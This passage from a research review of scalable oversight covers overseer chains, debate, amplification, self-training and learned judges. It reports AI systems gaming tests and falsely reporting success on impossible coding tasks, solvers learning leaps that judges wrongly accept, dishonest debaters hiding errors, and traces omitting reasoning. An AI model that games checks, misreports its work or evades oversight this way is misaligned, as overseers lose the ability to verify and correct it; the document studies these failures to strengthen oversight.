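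In the third experiment, language models filled every role, and the advantage mostly disappeared. Across five datasets, critiques at any layer gave little or no improvement over the models' first answers. Wen and colleagues also examined the questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly in some attempts but fewer than 70%. On competition mathematics, its accuracy rose from 31.7% for answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% over three layers of critique. On questions about common misconceptions, it rose from 25.7% to 39.6% with the first critique, then fell to 37.9% and 38.7% with the next two.

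A breakdown by input suggests why adding layers helped so little. When Qwen2.5-14B had one right and one wrong answer to criticize, it chose correctly 55.5% of the time, little better than chance. When both answers were wrong, it found the right answer 1.1% of the time. At the third layer, these figures were 52.3% and 1.3%. These are old models, and newer ones may be better critics, but a layer that mainly chooses between the reports it receives from below can't catch an error they share.

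None of these experiments varied the depth of the questions. They measure what extra layers add to exam and benchmark questions of mixed kinds.

### Chains of stronger overseers

Wen and colleagues stacked critics of similar ability on the same question. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a chain in which the overseers get stronger. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, until the chain reaches the model people want to control.

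They treat each layer as a contest scored on the Elo scale from chess. If the model being overseen is *d* points better at evading oversight than the overseer is at providing it, the overseer succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

In the simplest case, both skills rise point for point with general ability. Let *D* be the total gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let *A* be the advantage an overseer has over an opponent of equal general ability. With *n* equal layers, *d* is *D*/*n* − *A* at each layer. Every layer must succeed, so the chain succeeds with probability

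$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(D/n-A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

One of Engels and colleagues' examples has a total gap of 500 points and an overseer's advantage of 200:

| Layers | Opponent's lead at each layer | Success at each layer | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 10 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Adding layers makes each contest easier but creates more chances to fail. Two layers work best here. An overseer with a 200-point advantage succeeds at most 76% of the time per layer, no matter how finely the gap is divided, so a long enough chain almost always fails.

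The best number of layers depends on the advantage. If the advantage were 600 points in this example, three layers would be best, succeeding 79% of the time against 64% for one. With no advantage, one layer would be best but would succeed only 5% of the time, and each further layer would lower that rate.

Engels and colleagues also estimated these quantities for four simulated oversight tasks. With a gap of 400 points and the best number of layers, the predicted success rate was 9% to 14% on three of the tasks and 52% on the fourth, where a judge could succeed half the time by guessing. The success rate generally fell as the gap grew.

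Engels and colleagues' formula assumes that the layers are independent, which they acknowledge may not be true. For example, an overseer with an undetected flaw might miss the same flaw in the next model. The formula also uses a gap in general ability and has no term for a problem's depth. A deeper problem might reduce the chance of success at every layer, but their results don't show by how much.

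### Critics beyond their training range

No published experiment appears to have trained a critic on shallow problems and tested it on deeper ones with depth controlled. Last-digit arithmetic would suit such an experiment well, because a program could check whether each flaw a critic reports is real and count the flaws it misses.

The closest result compares training on easier and harder problems. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B on critiques that the model had written with a correct solution for reference. One version was trained on 10,000 examples from problems where several solvers gave few different answers, a rough sign that a problem is easy, and another on 10,000 from problems where they gave many. When the critics had to find the first error and also correct the solution, the version trained on easier problems had an F1 of 42.3%,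 against 38.1% for the version trained on harder ones and 40.2% for one trained without selecting problems this way. In a separate test that required a correct solution but not the location of the error, the easier and harder versions had about the same accuracy (56.2% and 55.8%). Easy problems can evidently be good training material for a critic, perhaps because it writes more accurate critiques of them. But these scores are averages over test problems of many levels, so they don't show how either critic did on the hardest.

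Evidence about length is mixed. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) found that critics' F1 falls as reasoning traces get longer, with a marked drop between 4,000 and 7,000 tokens. Saunders and colleagues had trained their critic on passages of up to 2,048 tokens and noticed no decline on passages up to nearly twice as long. But their observation was about summaries, and a longer story doesn't necessarily take a longer chain of reasoning to summarize.

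Other studies vary the strength of the solver. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter critic improved the answers of a 72-billion-parameter solver, though by less than it improved those of smaller solvers. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic trained on programming tasks reached 64.3% accuracy on a broader set of answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model than those it had trained on.

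Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a weak critic need only suggest a useful direction for revision. Their critic, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 40% of 60 competition problems alone. Its critiques raised the score of the much stronger Qwen3-8B from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems. The gain was larger with a different pair of models on a test of following instructions, where the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

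These comparisons don't include a solver that revises its answer without a critique, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt alone. When Saunders and colleagues made that comparison, choosing the best of several unaided revisions seemed to work better than using critiques. Jin and colleagues' training method also requires knowing the correct answer, because it keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct.

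## Building judgments of deep problems from checks of shallow ones

Some methods build a judgment of a deep problem from many judgments of shallow ones, so a supervisor who can check only shallow problems never has to check a deep one directly. With these methods, the supervisor doesn't have to rely on a judge's skill extending to deep problems by itself. Most experiments with these methods train solvers, but the same constructions could produce labels for a judge.

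### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. An overseer splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into easier ones. The model in training answers those, and the overseer combines its answers. The same model then trains on the combined answer and learns to answer the hard question directly.

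One of their tasks uses a permutation σ, which is a fixed rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 64. Applying it eight times to a number *x* gives σ⁸(*x*), a problem with a depth of eight. The overseer can look up one application at a time, and also knows rules such as

$$\sigma^8(x) = \sigma^4(\sigma^4(x))$$

Training works its way up from the small powers:

1. The overseer finds σ²(*x*) with two lookups. The model trains on such answers until it can give σ² directly.
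2. For σ⁴(*x*), the overseer asks the model for σ²(*x*), receives a number *y* and asks for σ²(*y*). The model trains on the reply as the answer to σ⁴(*x*).
3. For σ⁸(*x*), the overseer asks for σ⁴(*x*) and then for σ⁴ of the reply, and so on.

Reaching depth 8 takes three rounds, and reaching depth 32 takes five. In an interview with AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described the model after the second round as imitating a tree of questions two layers deep. Repeating the process gives a single model that stands in for a very large tree. In practice the rounds overlap, because the model trains on all the powers at once and the larger ones improve as the smaller ones become reliable. To save the overseer work, another model learns to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines replies, and it produces the training targets.

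Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks:

| Task | Question | How the overseer splits it | Splits collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | What is σᵏ(*x*), for *k* up to 63? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sums | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs matching a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
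| Shortest path | How far is it from one point of a network to another? | Find the first point on the way and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Group labels | Which label belongs to the group containing *x*? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |

For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on correct answers to the full questions. Amplification solved all five tasks, with at most modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification used only the thousands of splits in the table. This is the study's most attractive result, because the overseer only needs to be able to split questions.

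An appendix breaks down the results on permutation powers by number of layers. The model was always less accurate than the targets it imitated. The targets were slightly less accurate than the model's answers one layer down, because each target depends on more than one of those answers. These losses could compound across layers. If the model erred 1% of the time at each layer even with perfect replies from below, and also copied the errors in its targets, its accuracy on powers from 32 to 63 would be 0.99³¹, or 73%. A network can do better when the wrong targets are scattered, because it tends to learn the pattern that most targets fit. The models trained on these targets did nearly as well as models trained on correct answers, so the actual losses were evidently smaller.

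These experiments rest on some generous assumptions. The overseer was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. Each task also had a known way to split it, and the training questions had to cover every subquestion the overseer might ask. A model can't help with σ³² unless it has practised σ¹⁶, so the researchers chose a mix of powers that ensured it had this practice.

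Because of the last assumption, the model trained at every depth at which it was tested, on labels it had helped produce, so this was not a test of easy-to-hard generalization. The experiment does show that an overseer with only shallow abilities can generate good labels for deep problems, at least when the splits are known and exact.

Christiano and colleagues expected that many applications would use the amplified overseer to train a reward model. To judge a worked 32-step chain of last-digit arithmetic, the overseer could ask whether the first 16 steps are right and whether the last 16 are. It would then need only the rule that a chain is right when both halves are.

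### Following one path through a tree of claims

Splitting a 32-step chain in half five times gives a tree with 32 single steps at the bottom. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, follows only one path down such a tree.

Suppose a solver claims that a 32-step chain starting at 4 ends in 7, and a second model, the opponent, disputes this. The solver must state the digit after step 16, say 3. This splits the claim into two, that the first half leads from 4 to 3 and that the second half leads from 3 to 7. The opponent picks the one it considers false, and the solver splits that claim in the same way. After five rounds they disagree about a single step, which is all the judge has to check. If the solver's original claim was false, at least one of the two halves is false in every round, so an opponent who can work out the digits will always reach a false step.

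The procedure also works for less regular claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value, then narrows the dispute to a library call, and finally to which version of the library is in use. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

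In theory, a judge can settle extremely hard questions this way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates an earlier result that debate covers every problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly only after an astronomical amount of time. The paper argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on what models can learn. The original PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-checkable version is far too long to write out. The debaters then have to use the short version to find the right path through the long one.

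### Errors that nobody can locate

This guidance can fail. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

To defend an answer, the dishonest debater looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater asserts this claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has probably assumed several false claims without knowing which they are, and false assumptions can easily support a false conclusion. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only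 that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number has factors, so both know that one of the ten claims is false. But the honest debater can't say which one without finding a factor, and that can take far too long. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one divides the chosen range into ten again, so the chance that every guess has been right falls tenfold with each round.

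The judge can't simply distrust long arguments in which nobody can point to an error, because honest arguments can look the same. Two honest argument trees from the physics debates already had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. The largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about such a claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

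Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when checking steps at random would expose a false argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 50 at random. If a single wrong step is enough to make the conclusion false, the judge will miss it 95% of the time. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the judge will find one of them more than 99% of the time. When one wrong step is enough, the models would need enough computing power to go through every step. They note that a developer with that much computing power could skip the debate, have the models write out the whole argument, and run a trained judge over all of it. They think the problem may also limit iterated amplification.

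This trouble arises when the debaters know the answer from a method that has little to do with the steps under dispute. Depth alone doesn't cause it. A 32-step chain of last-digit arithmetic is deep and a single error ruins it, but any debater can find the error by recomputing the digits in order.

### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that an honest debater can win without finding the error. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true rather than attacking any of them. The prover then chooses a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. A human judges the last subclaim. Apart from a small initial reward, the prover earns more the further off the estimator's probability is, as long as the prover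 named the right direction.

In the prime-number example, the estimator can assign each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover can't locate the factors either, so whichever range it picks is probably empty, and the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. After another round of ten ranges, it is off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gets almost no reward for an argument whose error it can't find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can always keep a dishonest prover's average reward low.

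For an honest prover to win, two conditions must hold. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument, and the argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the truth of each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the conclusion would take errors in one-sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If the best available argument is too unstable, the prover loses even when it is right. (The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.)

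Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, simplify the procedure for the same class of problems. The first debater states which subclaims are true. The opponent can either win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim at random using calculated probabilities. If the first debater says that two-thirds of the studies are favourable but the majority is really against the drug, at least a quarter of those said to be favourable are not, so a random pick among them has at least a 25% chance of exposing the error. If the first debater relies on a majority of 50 out of 99, a single error could overturn the conclusion, so the opponent objects and wins.

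Prover-estimator debate guarantees honest answers only on average over many questions, while the newer version guarantees them on each question. In the newer version, honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

The chance of exposing a false claim after *d* layers of splitting is at least 1/ρᵈ, so about ρᵈ repetitions are enough to find an error with reasonable confidence. For three layers of 99 studies each and ρ = 4, that is on the order of 64 repetitions, whereas the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn what a human would say is to ask.

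This is a problem for derivations in which every step must be right. A claim that holds only if both of its halves hold has a ρ of 2, because an error in either half overturns it. Splitting a 32-step derivation in half five times therefore requires on the order of 2⁵, or 32, checks, which is no better than checking every step. The method saves work when evidence is redundant, as with the drug studies. For a chain of dependent steps, debate still needs an opponent who can locate the error.

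Depth also weakens the training signal in the original version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest prover a payoff of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 layers, that is 1/4,096, while the last round of the debate can be worth up to 1. All of these results are theorems about idealized debaters, and in real training a reward this small would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

### Growing the problems a little at a time

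Unlike the methods above, which need someone who knows how to split a problem, staged self-training needs only problems of gradually increasing size. A developer trains a solver on correct answers to small problems, has it answer slightly larger ones, discards the answers that look unreliable, and trains the solver on the rest. The developer then repeats the process with still larger problems.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tried this on a small transformer with 14 million parameters. It received correct answers only for the sizes in the second column:

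| Task | Sizes with correct answers | Filter | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, written with the last digit first | Up to 16 digits | None | 100 digits |
| Copying a string | Up to 10 characters | None | Over 120 characters |
| Addition, written normally | Up to 10 digits | Length | 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5 by 5 digits | Length and voting | 10 by 10 digits |
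| Finding a route through a maze | Up to 9 moves | Voting | 30 moves |

These are large extensions, but only some of them involve depth. Copying a string requires no step that depends on the result of another, and a carry rarely passes through many digits when two random numbers are added. The longer maze routes come closest to testing greater compositional depth. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues kept the routes at 9 moves and added more points to the maze, which tests the effect of clutter rather than depth.

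Success on the harder tasks depended on filtering the solver's answers. Without filters, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit multiplication reached only 13.7% after seven rounds. When the solver fails on a larger problem, its answer is usually too short, often because it has skipped a step, so the length filter removes answers that are much shorter than the longest in the batch. For the voting filter, Lee and colleagues trained several solvers from different random starting points and kept only the answers most of them agreed on. On 5-by-6-digit multiplication, single solvers were right 31% of the time on average, but when at least four out of five agreed, the answer was right 93.3% of the time.

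On the mazes, voting worked about as well as a program that checks whether each move is legal and whether the route ends in the right place. Checking only the moves worked much better than checking only the end point.

Wrong answers that get through can set off what Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche, in which errors at one problem size cause more errors at the next until accuracy collapses. Inserted errors that resembled the solver's own, such as dropped digits, did more damage than random ones. The solver also memorized its mistakes. Its accuracy on 19-digit sums it had previously got wrong fell further as training went on. It could still often treat these mistakes as exceptions and keep improving on other problems, and it tolerated more wrong answers in later rounds.

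Voting can't catch a mistake that all the solvers share. If they all skip the same step, the length filter will miss it too, because all the answers are equally short. A supervisor who can check only small problems wouldn't notice either. Lee and colleagues could measure progress because a program gave them the correct answers at every size, and their fastest schedules also used those answers. These schedules let the solver jump to every size at which its true accuracy was above 99%, which cut the rounds needed to reach 10-by-10 multiplication from 41 to 19. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a developer without correct answers would need some other sign of how far it is safe to jump.

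### Why some tasks extend further than others

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the variation for tasks that track a changing state, such as last-digit arithmetic with every intermediate digit written out.

How far a solver's skill extends depends on how many operations lead from one given state to another. If each step adds a digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, only adding 9 leads from 4 to 3. Huang and colleagues prove that on tasks where only one operation links any two states, a one-layer transformer trained on short problems can solve far longer ones without further training. At each step, it learns to attend almost entirely to the current state and the next operation.

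When last-digit arithmetic includes multiplication, several operations turn 4 into 3, such as "multiply by 3 and add 1" and "add 9". Huang and colleagues study an extreme case in which an operation can be any reshuffling of the states. There, other operations in the problem compete for the solver's attention, and longer problems contain more of them. They prove that training on short problems then extends only to a fixed multiple of the training length. Their theorem doesn't cover last-digit arithmetic with multiplication, but both cases share the feature that causes this limit, which is that different operations can take one state to the same next state.

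Staged self-training removes this limit. A solver trained on its own answers to problems of one length can solve problems twice as long, and training on its answers to those problems doubles the length again, so going from 4 steps to 128 takes five doublings. The experiments agree with the theory. On reshufflings of five states, accuracy at first improved only slightly on problems longer than those in training, but after several rounds of doubling it matched the results on the easier kind of task.

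This result is about solvers with a very simple design, but it supports the worry that a judge trained on short chains may fail to find the relevant earlier lines in a long one.

### Learning from a check on the final answer

If a reliable check on the final answer exists, a developer can use it in place of filters. But the check says nothing about which steps were right. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, ask when a solver can learn correct steps from such a check alone. Their solver already has all the skills it needs and must learn which to use at each step. Whether training makes it choose a skill more often depends on a ratio:

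$$R = \frac{\text{chance that the answer passes if the solver uses the skill at this step}}{\text{chance that the answer passes if it does not}}$$

Training favours the skill if *R* is above 1 and discourages it if *R* is below 1. If *R* stays above 1 by a fixed margin for every correct choice, and below 1 for every wrong one, the number of training rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which is slow but feasible. Barzilai and colleagues show that such a margin exists if each wrong step reduces the chance of a correct answer by some fixed factor.

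For other tasks, the margin almost vanishes with depth. One example is multiplying a hidden selection from a list of numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. Any wrong selection gives the right product half the time, so a partly correct selection is no better than a completely wrong one. With 32 numbers, *R* exceeds 1 by about one part in two billion at the start of training.

Last-digit arithmetic has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a solver gets each step right 70% of the time and otherwise writes a random wrong digit, with multipliers of 1, 3, 7 and 9. On four-step chains, the final digit is about five times as likely to be correct when a given step is right as when it is wrong. On 32-step chains, the ratio is only 1.00003, because the solver almost always makes mistakes at other steps, and the final digit is then right only by chance, about one time in ten. So the solver learns very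 little at depth 32 from even a perfect check on the final answer, unless it has first become reliable on shorter chains.

A weak solver can also learn the wrong steps. In another of their examples, the solver sees a 1 or a 2 with equal probability and writes two digits. The check always accepts "1, 1", and accepts "2, 2" only if the solver saw a 1. A solver that starts with a probability below one third of writing a 1 learns to always write "2, 2", which passes only half the time. If the probability starts above one third, the solver learns to write "1, 1" and always passes.

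*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the weak signal by building long solutions out of short blocks. Suppose a solver finds the right digit at the end of a four-step block half the time. A 32-step chain has eight blocks, so a single attempt at the whole chain gets them all right only once in 256 times. But if a check can confirm the digit at the end of each block, the solver can retry each block until it passes, and finish after about 16 block attempts on average. The number of attempts then grows in proportion to the number of blocks instead of exponentially.

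These confirmed digits turn each long problem into short training problems. The solver trains on them, with extra weight on blocks that it still gets wrong, because it needs to be very accurate before anyone chains its answers together. To guarantee that eight blocks in a row are all right three-quarters of the time, its error rate on single blocks must be at most 1 in 32. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that if the solver starts with a reasonable chance on short blocks, this procedure can reach any desired accuracy at the full length. The number of long problems it needs barely grows with their length. (A confirmed digit doesn't guarantee that the steps inside the block are right, and handling this takes up much of their proof.)

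Both theories depend on a check that works at every depth. Rajaraman and colleagues require the check to accept a guess exactly when it is correct, for any problem up to the full length. Barzilai and colleagues assume that the correct solution always passes, however many steps it has. A program can meet these conditions for arithmetic. But if the check is a judge trained on four-step chains, we don't know whether it is accurate on 32-step chains, and the theorems can't establish that because they assume the check works.

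Such a judge could still check a solution in four-step blocks. Each block starts from a digit that has already passed, so checking the digit at its end is a four-step problem, which is within the judge's training range. The judge's errors would accumulate from block to block, much as errors on single steps do. If it accepts every right digit and 5% of the wrong ones, a solver that is right half the time will get through all eight blocks with only correct digits 68% of the time. The later part of the procedure can't be divided up so easily, because it requires finding long problems that the solver still gets wrong as a whole. A judge that accepts more wrong answers on deeper problems would find few of these, and the solver would have little left to train on while it was still making mistakes.

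## Where answers cannot be computed or the solver is trained against the judge

In most of the controlled experiments, a program supplied the right answers, every step was written out, and the solver had not been trained against the judge that evaluated it. A developer who uses a judge to train an advanced AI system may have none of these advantages.

### When the solver learns what the judge accepts

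A judge's false acceptance rate depends on which wrong solutions it is given, and training the solver changes the mix. Suppose 90% of a solver's wrong solutions contain careless mistakes, which the judge accepts 5% of the time, and 10% contain plausible ones, which it accepts 90% of the time. Its false acceptance rate is then 13.5%. If the developer trains the solver only on accepted solutions, each kind of solution becomes more or less common according to how often the judge accepts it. The false acceptance rate rises to 62% after one round and 88% after two, although the judge hasn't changed.

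The solver may still improve. If right solutions pass more often than every kind of wrong one, they gain on all of them. The danger is a kind of wrong solution that passes more often than right ones do, and depth makes this more likely. Take again the judge that rejects 2% of right steps, and a solver that sometimes writes three right steps of last-digit arithmetic and then leaps to the end, stating a made-up digit as the result of all the remaining operations. If the judge accepts the leap 80% of the time, the figures are:

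| Depth | Right solutions that pass | Solutions with a leap that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 75% |
| 8 | 85% | 75% |
| 16 | 72% | 75% |
| 32 | 52% | 75% |

Training favours the full derivation on problems of up to 14 steps and the leap on longer ones. At 32 steps, each round multiplies the ratio of leaps to right solutions by about 1.4, so leaps are in the majority after 13 rounds even if they start out a hundred times rarer. If the solver learns to treat short and long problems differently, a developer who checks its work only at 4 and 8 steps will see the leaps disappear.

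Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the general effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before current reasoning models existed. They let a large reward model stand in for human preferences and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Then they optimized a chatbot's replies for a smaller model's score and watched the large model's score, which first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, the curve had the form

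$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the replies from the chatbot's usual ones (it is the square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β. Choosing the best of 16 replies gives a *d* of about 1.4, and choosing the best of 1,024 gives only 2.4. Re-ranking therefore puts rather mild pressure on a judge, which may be one reason why a judge can be useful for re-ranking and still fail as a reward for training. Gao and colleagues did not vary depth, so their curve doesn't show whether the peak comes earlier on deeper problems, as the arithmetic example would suggest.

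The closest evidence on larger problems comes from Yu, Xia and colleagues' small transformers, whose judging drifted towards false acceptance during reinforcement learning. A newer paper, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), compares rewards for steps with rewards for answers in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. One version was rewarded for a correct final answer, another for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution, and others for a mixture of the two.

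| Reward | Right answers (1,319 questions) | Logically valid traces (45 questions) | Steps matching the reference (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

Rewarding steps gave the most right answers and the fewest valid traces. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in these traces, whose individual calculations could look sound while the whole did not hang together. They were also the longest, differing from the reference solutions by 6.5 steps on average, against 3.6 with rewards for final answers. (The abstract describes the step-rewarded traces as more valid and closer to the reference length, but the paper's own table of results contradicts it.)

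The form of the reward could explain this. A trace with nine matching steps and one contradiction gets 90% of the reward, but would get nothing from a judge that requires every step to be right. Palandye and colleagues also reduced the reward for long traces, but only those more than 50% longer than the reference. However, a solver that had simply learned to exploit this reward should have a high share of matching steps, and the step-rewarded solver had the lowest share of all on the 45 questions. The validity figures correspond to 10 valid traces with step rewards, 18 with answer rewards and 27 with the mixed reward. Chance could have produced the gap between 10 and 18, but is less likely to explain the gap between 10 and 27.

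Adding a reward for the answer does not reliably fix the problem either. With 10% of the weight on steps and 90% on the answer, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with answer rewards alone. The experiment also used a program instead of a learned judge to compare the steps with reference solutions, and most GSM8K problems take between two and five steps. It is therefore evidence that step rewards can leave the whole argument unsound, but not that a judge trained on shallow problems becomes easier to fool on deeper ones.

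### Fresh labels and proof checkers

A developer can respond to over-optimization by continuing to collect labels. After each round, supervisors label a sample of the solver's current solutions and the judge trains on those labels, so it stops rewarding a trick soon after the trick becomes common. The labeled solutions must be deep enough to include those where the judge rewards the trick, but they don't have to reach the full depth. In the arithmetic example, supervisors would find the leaps by labeling 16-step solutions. If they labeled only 8-step solutions, they would see the solver making fewer leaps over time.

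The 8-step labels still have some use. Supervisors can deliberately write leaps into 8-step solutions, then measure how often the judge accepts them and how often it rejects correct steps. If neither rate changes with depth, they can calculate from the two rates that leaps will start to benefit the solver at 15 steps. But this works only for tricks that somebody has thought of, and a solver under training may find others.

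Where the task allows it, a formal proof checker such as Lean is a stronger safeguard. Unless the checker has a bug, a solver cannot learn to get a false step past it, however long the proof. A developer still needs to know that the formal statement means what people intended. If the solver writes both the statement and the proof, it may learn to state something easier to prove.

Automatic tests of a program are a weaker check than a proof, because a program can pass every test without doing its job. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but a solver given a problem too deep for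 it is in a similar position, because it can't solve the problem honestly either.

Paul Christiano helped invent the use of human feedback to train language models. According to the summary of his November 2026 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects fixing exploits and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than they are.

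### When the written steps leave out the reasoning

A judge that checks steps can check only the steps the solver writes down. Suppose a solver works through a 32-step chain but writes four lines, each giving the digit after another eight operations. To check one line, the judge has to work out eight operations, but the chains it trained on had only four steps.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how training on final answers affects reasoning traces. They used two measures. The first, causal importance, asks whether the trace influences the solver's answer. They cut the trace off after each token *k*, make the solver answer at once, and record the probability *pₖ* that it gives to the answer it reached with the full trace of *T* tokens. The score is

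$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the solver had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model can get an answer from the trace. After the solver's answer was deleted from the trace, GPT-4o mini answered once with the question and the trace, and once with the trace alone. The trace counts as sufficient if the two answers agree. This standard is lenient in one respect, since a trace can meet it with steps missing. It is also strict, because a trace that refers back to numbers in the question may fail even though a judge with the question could check every line.

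In the main experiment, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency on 17. On 18 of them, causal importance ended below 0.1. On one matrix puzzle, the solver could score better while its traces shrank to a rough plan with no intermediate results. They also trained solvers to answer directly, without writing a trace. On puzzles where both measures ended below 0.15, the direct solvers did about as well as the ones that wrote traces, or better.

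Low sufficiency is a bigger obstacle to checking a deep solution than low causal importance, because the trace may omit lines the judge needs. If the trace is a complete and correct derivation, the answer is right even if the solver guessed it first and wrote the derivation afterwards, so low causal importance alone doesn't make correctness harder to judge. Causal importance matters when people read a trace to find out how a solver works, for example to predict what it will do on a problem they can't check.

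The trouble may be confined to puzzles that are easy enough to solve without writing. The results give this some support, since both measures rose reliably on the puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, which are probably the ones where writing helped most. If so, a solver that needs its trace for a 32-step problem would have to write most of the steps. But the depth at which a solver needs to write is not fixed. A network that merges neighbouring operations may have enough layers to do 32 steps of last-digit arithmetic without writing any of them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

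Developers can counteract this. In the same experiments, a small amount of training on good traces before reinforcement learning substantially raised both causal importance and sufficiency, which kept rising afterwards. Traces with higher sufficiency before training also tended to have higher sufficiency after it, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Rewarding both measures directly, in addition to correct answers, improved them without lowering accuracy or requiring expert traces. However, the sufficiency reward is based on another model's answers, so the solver is again learning to satisfy a judge.

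For regular problems, a simpler remedy is to have a program reject any solution that doesn't give each operation its own line. This rules out the leaps in the earlier example at every depth. In ordinary mathematics or research, people would first have to agree on how much a single step may contain.

### Judging when nobody knows the answer

A program can detect that a judge has failed at 32 steps of last-digit arithmetic, but no such program exists for much of the work people want AI systems to do. Bowkis and colleagues examine an important case for AI safety, in which AI agents take over the research on making their own successors safe. This research produces an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are honest.

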